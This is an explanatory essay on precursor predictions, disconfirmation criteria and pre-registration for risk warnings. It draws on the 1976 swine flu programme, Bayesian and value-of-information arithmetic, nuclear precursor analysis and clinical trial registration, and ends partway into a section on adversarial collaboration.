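# Precursor predictions and pre-registered disconfirmation criteria for risk warnings

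## What it means to state in advance what would lower a risk estimate

A person who warns of a catastrophe can put precursor predictions and disconfirmation criteria on record before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will come. A precursor prediction names something that people should observe in the lead-up to it, and a disconfirmation criterion names a finding that would make the warner think it less likely. The catastrophe itself is a poor test of a warning, because a warning is only useful before the event and a successful response may prevent the event. People can use earlier observations to assess the warning while they still have a choice to make.

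### The swine flu decision of March 1976

In February 1976 the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified an unfamiliar influenza virus in samples from army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom had died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, then director of the CDC, and his colleague Donald Millar later wrote in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that they were worried because people under 50 had no antibodies to the new strain and blood tests showed that it had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits.

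On 10 March Sencer chaired a meeting of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who advise the government on vaccines. The fullest account is a history that the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg wrote at the request of the next Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare. According to the chapter *Sencer Decides* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), nobody at the meeting thought the chance of a pandemic was negligible. Most members put it between 2% and 20% but didn't share their estimates. The members agreed that manufacturers should produce the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it.

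Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington's public health school, wanted to separate making the vaccine from injecting it. He asked at what point the government would stop preparing to immunize everybody and store the vaccine instead, and he wanted that point stated in terms of both the preparations and the disease. Harold Schmeck of the *New York Times*, who attended as an observer, recalled that the question "was not answered."

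Sencer had reasons for letting the question drop. The day before, he and his staff had discussed stockpiling and dismissed it. A flu shot takes two weeks to work, while infection makes people ill within days. They also expected air travellers to carry the virus across the country faster than clinics could respond. A fellow official pointed out how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Sencer then wrote a memorandum that presented the choice as "go or no go". In it, he tied mass immunization to the manufacturers' deadline for buying eggs, two weeks away, although only the decision to manufacture had to be made by then.

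Officials expressed less uncertainty as the proposal moved up through the government. On 15 March David Mathews, the Secretary, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. Neustadt and Fineberg reproduce the note in *Cooper Endorses*. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole country.

Alexander raised the question again in a letter to Sencer that spring, which appears in the chapter *Field Trials*, and this time he more or less answered it himself. He saw no need to carry out the vaccination plan without another swine flu outbreak, and he thought there would still be time for caution if no significant outbreaks had appeared by September. He wrote that "the subject is dead" if they did appear in the United States or the Southern Hemisphere.

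None appeared. In *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, Dowdle (2006), a CDC virologist at the time, dates the change in the evidence to early April, when Fort Dix began to look like an isolated event. In April and May, a group of investigators polled 15 scientists, who put the probability of further outbreaks at 0.10. In June, Alexander and Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, argued for holding the influenza vaccine in reserve. CDC officials replied that immunizing the country would take two to three months, while a pandemic strain could become widespread in less than two. Most of the advisers sided with the CDC.

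Mass vaccination began in October. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the CDC had no evidence that the virus was spreading. Officials then suspended the programme because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, seemed to be more common among the vaccinated, not because months had passed without the disease.

Sencer and Millar still defend the programme, arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist who had pressed hardest for immediate vaccination, also stood by his position in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. They have a point. An estimate of a 10% chance was not necessarily bad just because the event did not happen, and it may well have justified making the vaccine. The decision to start vaccinating people is harder to defend, and Sencer and Millar themselves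 call it "worthy of serious question and debate".

### Why the question became a recommendation

Congress's audit office had recommended that future programmes include fixed points for re-evaluation. Sencer replied that officials had already re-evaluated this one three times. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg write that this had not helped because nobody had written down the assumptions behind the March decision in enough detail to check them later. In public, Ford had attached no "ifs" to the programme beyond the uncertainty about whether a pandemic would come. As long as his health officials told him that a pandemic remained possible, with a probability "unknown", he had no grounds for changing course, however many months passed without signs of one.

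They would have preferred officials to break the decision into parts and put a probability on each. Two people who give different numbers have to explain their reasoning. But they doubted that public health officials would do it, since Sencer and his superior Theodore Cooper were proud of having refused to give numbers. So they offered a general form of Alexander's question as the nearest substitute: "What evidence on which things, when and why, would make us change" the proposed course, and what would we change it to? They expected resistance to this too, because detailed answers expose disagreement among experts who can otherwise agree on a conclusion, and they thought the Secretary would have to insist.

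They also sketched a possible answer for 1976. Sencer could have asked for preparations to go ahead and made the start of mass vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Fineberg returned to the question in *Epidemic Science in Real Time* (2009), an editorial he wrote with Mary Elizabeth Wilson during that year's swine flu outbreak. Fineberg and Wilson also used the question to guide research, arguing that researchers should seek whatever information could lead to a different course of action.

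### The basic terms

A **credence** is the probability a person gives to a claim. The committee members' private odds were credences, and they rested on judgement because nobody had a long run of similar outbreaks to count.

A **precursor prediction** is a statement, made before the outcome, of what someone expects to observe on the way to a hazard. For example, a forecaster in 1976 could have predicted that if a pandemic was coming that autumn, the virus would cause outbreaks in the Southern Hemisphere during the winter flu season there.

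A **disconfirmation criterion** is a finding, named in advance, that would lower the warner's credence in the hazard. The finding need not lower that credence to zero, and it does not settle what to do. Someone whose credence fell from 20% to 5% over the summer of 1976 could still have wanted the swine flu vaccine stockpiled. The answer to the last part of Alexander's question, about which course to change to, depends on the expense and harm of each option as well as on credences.

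**Pre-registration** means putting a prediction or analysis plan on a dated record before anyone sees the data, so that people can't choose the test after learning the answer. Alexander did this only in part, naming a test in advance but in a private letter to Sencer.

**Resolution** means settling a forecast or bet as true or false by a stated rule. The letter used the word "significant" for outbreaks without making clear whether a handful of infected farm workers would count. In the two years before Fort Dix, a few people had caught swine influenza, apparently from pigs. Alexander probably thought such cases would not count, but an official who wanted to press on could have claimed that they did.

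### The preparedness paradox

In August 1957, with another pandemic on the way, US Surgeon General Leroy Burney told state health officers that they would be "criticized either for doing too much or for doing too little" (quoted in Dowdle). Part of the difficulty is that successful prevention averts the disaster that would have shown the warning was right, which people now call the preparedness paradox.

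*Mechanics of pandemics* (2026) explains why a deadly epidemic under control looks much like a harmless one to most people. If a pathogen puts many of its victims in hospital, a small number of simultaneous cases will overwhelm the wards. Any successful response therefore has to keep infections so rare that most people never know anyone who is ill.

It follows that people should not dismiss a warning merely because the disaster failed to arrive. The trouble is that the same reasoning protects false warnings. Reuel Stallones, another member of the 1976 committee, explained the case for vaccination with a table of four cells: a programme or no programme, a pandemic or no pandemic. The same cells show what can happen to the claim "disaster unless we act":

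| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **People act** | They did too little, or acted too late | The action worked |
| **People do not act** | The warning was right | They were lucky, or the disaster is still to come |

A defender of the warning has a reply for every cell, and the replies may be true. Only the outcome in the bottom right cell counts against the claim at all, and then only if the warner gave a date and a fairly high probability. A persuasive warner will never see that outcome, because people will have acted on the warning.

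### How an intermediate step can still be tested

The solution is to predict something that the protective action could not have changed, such as what happens before the action takes effect or in places it does not reach.

Both were available in 1976. Between April and September, nobody outside the vaccine trials had received the swine flu vaccine, so vaccination could not explain the lack of outbreaks. The Southern Hemisphere was going through its flu season without a mass vaccination programme. Even in December, after more than 40 million injections, most Americans remained unvaccinated. The preparedness paradox therefore cannot explain why this warning did not come true, because the virus failed to spread despite ample opportunity among unprotected people.

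In the spring, however, the warning was hard to disconfirm for another reason. Some virologists suspected that the virus might be spreading without symptoms, "seeding itself" for an eruption in the next flu season. The history of 1918 gave them some support, since Sencer and Millar note that an outbreak at an army camp that April came months before the wide outbreaks of late summer. On that view, an absence of outbreaks in September would be much stronger evidence against the warning than an absence in April. A prediction should therefore specify the date after which an absence of outbreaks would lower the risk estimate. A warner can also make a prediction that tests for silent spread directly. Blood tests had already found infections among the recruits at Fort Dix, and a warner who believed in silent spread could have predicted antibodies in the wider population.

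The CDC's best argument was about timing. If a virus can cross the country faster than the population can be vaccinated, waiting for an outbreak before starting injections means starting too late. Whether that was true in 1976 remains in dispute. One state health commissioner told Neustadt and Fineberg that his state could have vaccinated everyone within reach in six weeks. But even if the CDC was right, it could have answered Alexander by naming an earlier sign, or by saying how many months without an outbreak would be enough to call off the injections.

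### The parts of a complete commitment

A warner who wants others to be able to check a warning has to supply five things.

1. **The observation.** It needs a threshold and a place, so that a stranger could tell whether it had happened.
2. **The date.** Without one, "not yet" is always available as a reply.
3. **The judge.** Someone other than the warner should decide, using a source named beforehand, and the rule should cover what happens if the data never arrive.
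4. **The present credence.** Readers cannot tell whether a person has changed their mind unless they know where that person started.
5. **The credence after each result.** This shows how much the test matters to the warner. If both results leave the number where it was, the observation is no test of the warning at all.

Alexander's letter gave a date and most of an observation, but no judge or credences. Ford's announcement had none of the five elements.

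Suppose a plant scientist warns that a new strain of wheat rust, a fungal disease, could devastate a region's harvests in the coming years unless farmers take it seriously. "Could" gives no probability, "the coming years" has no end date, and "devastate" might mean losing a tenth of the crop or all of it. If the harvests are good, the scientist can credit the farmers who sprayed, or say the outbreak is still to come. The warning may be sound, but it is worded too vaguely to test.

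On 1 March, a second scientist posts a dated statement on a public website. She gives a 20% probability that the strain will destroy more than a third of the region's wheat next year if farmers do not spray. Her test is whether the national plant-health laboratory, which is monitoring 40 plots across the region, confirms the strain in at least five of them by 30 April, before the spraying season starts. She will raise her estimate to 50% if it does and lower it to 10% if it does not. These three figures are consistent only if she now thinks the first result has a one in four chance. The laboratory publishes its count on 15 May, and the test is void if fewer than 30 plots have usable samples.

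Her forecast about the harvest may never resolve, because the farmers may well spray, but the count from the plots will. If the laboratory gets samples from all 40 plots and finds the strain in two, she is committed to a credence of 10%, and her readers can hold her to it whether or not the farmers spray.

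## How much a precursor can prove: the probability theory

The plant scientist who warned of wheat rust said she would raise her probability that the hazard was real from 20% to 50% if the laboratory found the strain in at least five plots, and lower it to 10% if it did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows what she must believe for those figures to make sense. The formula combines her starting probability with her estimates of how likely the observation is if the hazard is real and if it is not.

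### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Write H for the claim that a hazard is real, meaning that a disaster will come unless somebody prevents it. Write E for the precursor. P(H) is the credence before anyone looks, and P(H | E) is the credence after seeing E. Bayes' rule is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same rule is often easier to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

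odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction at the end is the **likelihood ratio**, which is how many times as probable the observation is if the hazard is real as if it is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the credence unchanged.

Suppose a warner is 20% confident that a hazard is real and names a precursor that has a 0.8 probability of appearing if the hazard is real and 0.3 if it is not. In 100 such warnings, the hazard would be real in 20, and the precursor would appear in 16 of those. It would also appear in 24 of the 80 false alarms. The hazard is therefore real in 16 of the 40 warnings where the precursor appears, so seeing it should raise the warner's credence to 40%. The hazard is real in only 4 of the 60 warnings where the precursor does not appear, so not seeing it should lower the credence to about 6.7%.

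Before looking for the sign, the warner has a 40% chance of ending with an estimate of 40% and a 60% chance of ending with one of 6.7%. Weighted by those chances, the two estimates average 20%, the warner's starting estimate. The average must match the starting estimate because every real hazard either shows the sign or doesn't. So if seeing the sign would raise someone's estimate, not seeing it must lower it.

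The downward step can be very small, though. A more dramatic sign might have a probability of 0.05 if the hazard is real and 0.01 if it is not. Seeing it would raise the credence from 20% to 56%, but not seeing it would lower it only to 19.3%. A warner who lists only dramatic signs therefore risks almost nothing. A useful disconfirmation criterion requires a sign that would very probably appear if the hazard were real.

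The plant scientist's figures imply a 62.5% chance that the laboratory will find the strain in five plots if the harvest is in danger, and about a 16% chance if it is not. A colleague who thinks the strain often turns up in harmless amounts can dispute the 16% figure.

### What prevention does to the sign

Now suppose people act on the warning early and suppress the precursor as well as the disaster. The chance of seeing the precursor when the hazard is real falls from 0.8 to 0.35, while the chance of seeing it in a false alarm stays at 0.3. Not seeing it then lowers the credence only from 20% to about 18.8%, and seeing it raises the credence only to 22.6%. The precursor is then nearly useless as evidence, even if the laboratory measures it as carefully as before.

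A useful precursor therefore has to come before the preventive action can affect it. One example is whether swine flu broke out in the summer of 1976, before vaccination began. If the warner can't be sure when people will act, the commitment should give two sets of figures, one in case they act before the precursor is due and one in case they don't. Otherwise the warner can wait for the result and then decide how much prevention to assume.

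### Risky predictions and severe tests

The philosopher of science Karl Popper reached a similar standard without the arithmetic. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he compared Einstein's theory of gravity with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by a definite amount, and astronomers photographing the 1919 eclipse could have found that it did not. Adler's theory could explain both a man who drowned a child and a man who died trying to save one. Popper held that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that people who did not know the theory would have expected something else (in Bayesian terms, P(E | not H) has to be low).

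In 1967 the psychologist Paul Meehl complained that psychologists were making predictions that had little risk of failing. A typical study predicted that one group would score higher than another. But most human traits correlate at least slightly with most others, so a large enough study will nearly always find some difference, and the difference will go the predicted way about half the time even if the theory is worthless. Passing such a test gives a likelihood ratio of at most 2, which would raise a credence of 20% to at most 33%. "Tensions will rise" and "there will be more incidents" also predict only a direction.

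Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed the claim as false, were it false. Mayo is not a Bayesian and assesses the testing procedure rather than anyone's credence, so her approach emphasises how the warner got the evidence. Suppose a warner watches ten independent signs, each with a 0.3 chance of appearing in a false alarm, and afterwards publicises whichever one turned up. The chance that at least one appears in a false alarm is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A reader who gave the warning a 20% chance of being right, and learns only that the warner found something, should raise that to 20.5% at most. If the warner had named one sign beforehand, the reader could have used 0.3 as the chance of seeing it in a false alarm.

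Bayesians can get the same answer by treating "the warner found at least one sign" as the evidence. In practice, though, readers rarely know how many signs the warner was watching unless the warner pre-registered them.

### Updates a warner can foresee

Someone who knows that future evidence will raise their credence should have raised it already. In an essay on AI risk written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained what this principle does and does not rule out.

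The average change someone expects in their confidence, weighted by probability, has to be zero, but they can still expect to move in a particular direction. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming slightly more confident. The 1% chance that their confidence will fall to zero balances the likely small increase.

Carlsmith's main example was GPT-6, then a hypothetical model. Suppose a person thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their estimate today should be 42%. If they say 10% because the danger does not feel real yet, they are ignoring what they already believe about GPT-6. Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. He had published a 5% estimate for catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% estimate that people would build the relevant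 kind of AI by then. Together these implied a risk of about 8% if the AI was built, and he realised that in that case he would be much more frightened than 8% suggested.

A person should also never assign more than a 1 in *x* chance to their credence growing *x*-fold. At a credence of 1%, a chance greater than one in ten of later reaching 10% would make the average of their possible future credences more than 1%. The same limit applies to the doubts of people who are nearly certain of disaster, so someone at 99.99% should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

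*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes a forecaster who ran into this problem after putting the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at one in 100 million. On a call with other participants, the forecaster suggested there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their mind, and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. It then occurred to them that the forecast might be too low, and they raised it tenfold. They could also have restored consistency by agreeing to lower the forecast if the seven years passed without such events.

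The rule covers only changes of mind that a person would endorse. Carlsmith's exception is someone who is afraid of flying and knows they will think a crash more likely once on board. That gives them no reason to think it more likely now.

### Hazards that give no warning

One objection is that some disasters arrive without any signs. In an example Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Katja Grace, a person in a boat heading down a river is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, they will see a notice saying so at the one-mile point. If there is, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their credence that they will die is 8% at the start and rises to 10% once they pass the one-mile point without seeing a notice. After that, they can't tell whether the waterfall is big or small until they reach the edge.

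If a theory says that a hazard will give no early signs, every early observation is equally likely whether or not the hazard is real, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. This position is coherent, and Carlsmith thinks that some risks from AI may be like this. But someone who holds it can't treat apparent signs as evidence for the hazard while denying that their absence is evidence against it. Carlsmith recalls a worried researcher saying in 2018 that he would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", which is inconsistent with Bayes' rule. People who warn of a hazard but expect no early signs can at least commit to never citing any as evidence.

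The warner can usually commit to more than this. In the boat example, only the size of the waterfall is hidden, and the notice would lower the credence in dying from 8% to zero. Other theories of sudden disaster, including the argument that humanity will get only one try at controlling a superintelligent AI, also rest on earlier steps that people can check, so the warner can name a finding that would undermine one of them.

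Years without a disaster can also count as evidence if the warner states a rate. Suppose someone gives their warning a 20% chance of being right and says that, if it is right, the disaster has a 10% chance of striking in each year of exposure. Ten years of exposure without a disaster should then lower that 20% to 8%. The warner also has to say when the exposure begins, since earlier years without a disaster don't count as evidence.

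A warner may be unsure whether the hazard would give signs. In the earlier example, suppose a real hazard is equally likely to be a kind that gives the usual signs with probability 0.8 or a sudden kind that gives none of its own, so that signs appear with probability 0.3, as in a false alarm. If no sign appears, the credence in the hazard should fall from 20% to 13.8%. The credence in the sudden kind rises slightly, from 10% to 10.8%, while the credence in the kind with signs falls from 10% to 3.1%. So a warner who responds to a missing sign by saying "then it must be the sudden kind" is partly right, but should still be less worried overall. The virologists who suspected in 1976 that swine flu was "seeding itself" without symptoms were in much the same position.

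The remaining case is a warner who is certain there will be no signs, cannot name a step that anyone could check, and gives no rate. This person may be right but has nothing to put on record, so others can judge the warning only by the argument for it.

### Choosing between possible precursors

Most warners can think of many precursors and need to rank them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how experts and practised forecasters judge long-term risks, uses two measures. One is **value of information (VOI)**, which is how far a person expects the answer to a question to move their own credence. Rosenberg and colleagues use U for the main question, here whether the catastrophe happens, and C for a possible **crux**, a question whose answer would change the person's view of U.

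To compare a new credence *p* with an old credence *q*, they use a quantity that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with logarithms to base 10:

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*))

VOI is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

In one of their examples, a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the forecast will drop to 6.2%, and if it does not, the forecast will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 25%, as it should be. The divergence is 0.054 for the drop and 0.0025 for the rise. Weighting these the same way gives a VOI of about 0.0127.

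Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244 to this forecaster, so the crux provides about 5% of that maximum. By the same measure, the precursor in the first worked example provides about 17%, and prevention cuts that to about 0.2%.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between old and new beliefs can match what new information is worth to somebody making a decision. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that no ordinary distance between the beliefs can do this, including the number of percentage points a credence moves.

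*The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) points out that the expected value of information depends on the probabilities a person starts with. This is a weakness of VOI, because an overconfident person will think most questions hardly worth asking. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the case of a forecaster who starts with a probability of one in a million, for whom even the best possible question has a tiny VOI. The paper therefore reports VOI as a percentage of each person's maximum. This makes people easier to compare, but it cannot correct a bad starting probability.

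**Value of discrimination (VOD)** is how far the answer to a question should narrow or widen the gap between two people. Their disagreement D is the sum of the divergences in both directions:

D(*a*, *b*) = KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*)

VOD = D now − [P\*(C) × D if C + P\*(not C) × D if not C]

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate P\*, a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means the two should end up closer together, and a negative one further apart.

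In their illustration, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will arrive, while Bob puts the chance at 1%. Alice gives a 60% chance of catastrophe whether or not AGI arrives. Bob gives 60% if it arrives and 0.4% if it does not, which comes to about 1% overall. Their disagreement is now 1.28, and it would vanish if AGI arrived and grow to about 1.53 if it did not. With a compromise probability of 50% that AGI arrives, the VOD is roughly 0.5, or 40% of the present disagreement.

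The question has no VOI for Alice, who would stay at 60% either way, but it would do a lot to settle her disagreement with Bob. Neither of them believes the 50% figure. Bob is almost certain that AGI will not arrive, so he should expect to finish slightly further from Alice than he began. VOD is therefore most useful to a third party choosing questions for both of them.

### How engineers put a number on a near miss

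Nuclear engineers have had to learn from precursors because accidents that damage a reactor's core are too rare for them to learn much from. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports three to five such accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide.

In 1978 a review committee advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse potentially serious precursors as they appeared. The NRC set up a programme to do this after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts start with a model of the plant that sets out which combinations of failures would lead to core damage. They enter what went wrong and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed.

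If something disturbed the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, the result is a conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the probability of core damage given that event. If a part was broken for a while but nothing else happened, the analysts calculate how much the fault added to the risk. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) gives the formula, in which *f* is the yearly frequency of core damage with the fault, *f*₀ is the normal frequency, and *T* is how long the fault lasted in years:

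increase in probability = (1 − e^(−*fT*)) − (1 − e^(−*f*₀*T*))

Suppose a broken backup generator raises the frequency from 2 to 6 in 100,000 per year and nobody notices for three months. The added probability is about 1 in 100,000. The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if the added probability is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand, so this fault would be a precursor but not a significant one.

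The programme's list of significant precursors runs from the 1970s to 2002, and includes these:

| Date | Plant | What went wrong | Probability of core damage, or increase in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1977 | Davis-Besse | A pressure relief valve stuck open | 0.1% |
| December 1977 | Davis-Besse | Both emergency feedwater pumps failed a test | 3% |
| March 1978 | Rancho Seco | Faulty instruments hid a loss of cooling water in the steam generator | 30% |
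| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | Inspectors found cracked nozzles and damage to the head of the reactor vessel | 0.6% |

The same kind of relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island 18 months after the first of these events. Analysts calculated the 0.1% figure only afterwards, because the programme did not yet exist.

The NRC applies its thresholds even when an event looks alarming. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the probability of core damage was 6 in a million. Each plant has its own threshold for events that shut down a reactor. Waterford's was 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor. Plant operators filed 165 event reports that year. Reviewers set aside 141 at the first screening and found nine precursors among the other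 24. An inspection identified a tenth precursor.

The count can also be evidence that the danger is not growing. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten years of the programme, and no upward trend. It concludes that the industry's risk management is working. But two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total risk, so a single bad event could matter more than years of low counts. *The Fair Reward Problem* (2019) also warns against taking credit for near misses that ended well by luck. Hundreds of precursors have been far from negligible, and the paper argues that managers become overconfident if nobody penalises them for the severe ones.

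These probabilities depend on the accuracy of the plant models. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* argues that analysts underestimate the frequency of nuclear events costing more than a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. A model that omits a route to core damage will give too low a probability for every precursor on that route. Nuclear engineers can compare their models with decades of event reports, but someone warning of an unprecedented catastrophe often has to estimate the likelihoods by judgement.

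## Trial registration and registered reports: what advance commitment changed in science

Someone who warns of a risk, watches for ten signs and publicises whichever one appears has hardly tested the warning. Medical researchers face the same temptation, because a trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and other outcomes, and one of these will often improve by chance. Journals and governments have therefore pressed researchers to name the main outcome before they see the results, and other researchers have studied what difference this made.

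### How trial registration works

Trial registration means filing a trial's plan on a public register, ideally before the first patient enrols. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, the organisers give the trial's purpose, design and locations, who can take part, and which outcomes they will measure. The **primary outcome** is the main measure of whether the treatment worked, and all the others are secondary outcomes.

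Each entry is dated and public. The organisers can edit it later, but the register keeps the old versions, so readers can check which outcomes the organisers had named when the trial began.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) describes how trial registration became a requirement. In 1997, Congress passed a law that created the register and required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Soon after 2001, many major journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance.

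### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

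Because the split is so clean, anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop equally well. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some candidates. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), so the drop did not come from researchers switching to comparisons with effective older drugs. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more common. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving a new drug less to add, and the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

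The timing is also a problem, because 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before the register opened in 2000 and so can't have registered at the outset. Registering midway can still commit researchers to an outcome before they see the results, but some of these teams may have chosen their primary outcome years before they had to register it.

The later trials' other measures are the best evidence that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier papers never identified a primary outcome. The earlier researchers therefore had enough freedom to produce most of the difference in success rates by picking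 their best result, though this doesn't prove that they did.

The 8% figure is probably too low for large trials in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials across medicine, and 33 of them (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

### Checking papers against the register

A dated entry does little good unless somebody compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in autumn 2015. The journals had endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which let researchers change their outcomes as long as they disclose the change. For each trial, the team found the last list of outcomes dated before the trial began and searched the paper for each one. This took one to seven hours per trial.

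The researchers had correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without declaring them as new. Replacing or adding outcomes in this way is called **outcome switching**.

Goldacre and colleagues found at least one breach of the guidelines in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each of those 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* printed 16 out of 20, after an average delay of 150 days, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal* told the team that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

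The figure of 58 may overstate the problem, because one missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count, and the team did not judge whether a switch had changed a trial's conclusion. In 13 trials, though, the researchers left out a primary outcome altogether. An earlier review found eight studies that had examined how switching affected results. Switching favoured statistically significant findings in half of the trials.

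Goldacre and colleagues had no comparable set of trials from before registration, so they could not tell whether outcome switching had become rarer. Registration did let them detect it. They also added two outcomes to their own plan after the project began, and declared both in the paper as the guidelines require.

### Registered reports

A registered trial can still be hard to publish if it finds no effect. A **registered report** avoids this problem because the journal decides whether to publish before the results exist.

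The review has two stages. In the first, researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data. Reviewers criticise the plan while the researchers can still improve it, and the journal either rejects the study or promises to publish it whatever the results. In the second, after the researchers have collected their data, reviewers check that they followed the plan and that their conclusions fit the evidence, but the journal can't reject the paper for disappointing results.

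Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% success rate is suspicious even without the comparison. Psychologists usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so only about 80% of studies would succeed even if every hypothesis were true. Some failures must therefore have gone unpublished or been turned into successes during the analysis.

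The 44% is harder to interpret because researchers may choose this format for hypotheses they already doubt, such as someone else's surprising result. The lower success rate would then reflect their choice of question. Scheel and colleagues think less selective reporting plausibly explains part of the gap, but they do not attribute all of it to that.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary pre-registration, where researchers file a plan but no journal reviews it or promises to publish. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons in psychology. Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of pre-registered papers and 79% of others, while Toth and colleagues found 48% and 66%. Both teams counted registered reports as pre-registered, which may account for some of the difference. *Preregistration in practice* also reports a new comparison, which did not find a lower share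 of positive results in pre-registered studies than in similar studies that were not pre-registered.

### Departures from the plan

One reason for the weaker effect may be that many researchers do not follow their plans closely. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first papers to earn a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, which had awarded the badges without reviewing the plans. They could not tell which document was the final version for four of the 38 plans, and another seven plans left out basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis.

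That left 27 studies to check. Two followed their plans exactly and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one undisclosed departure, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* similarly found that only four papers (28%) kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

Some departures were trivial, as when a team that had planned to test 80 children recruited an extra one by mistake and said so. Others were sensible, since a researcher may find that the data violate an assumption behind the planned analysis. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that sticking to a faulty plan can itself produce invalid conclusions. Researchers can depart from such a plan and still keep the benefit of having one if they disclose what they changed, so that readers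 can judge whether the test was still hard to pass.

### Adversarial collaboration

Researchers who write their own plan can choose a test they expect to pass. In an **adversarial collaboration**, people who disagree design a study together and agree on the test in advance, so each side can object if the other's prediction is too safe. Forecasters who disagree about AI risk have tried this, but the largest scientific example concerns consciousness.

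It set two theories against each other. Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed, holds that people become conscious of something when a network of brain regions, especially at the front, broadcasts information about it across the brain. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network influence one another as a whole. Its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

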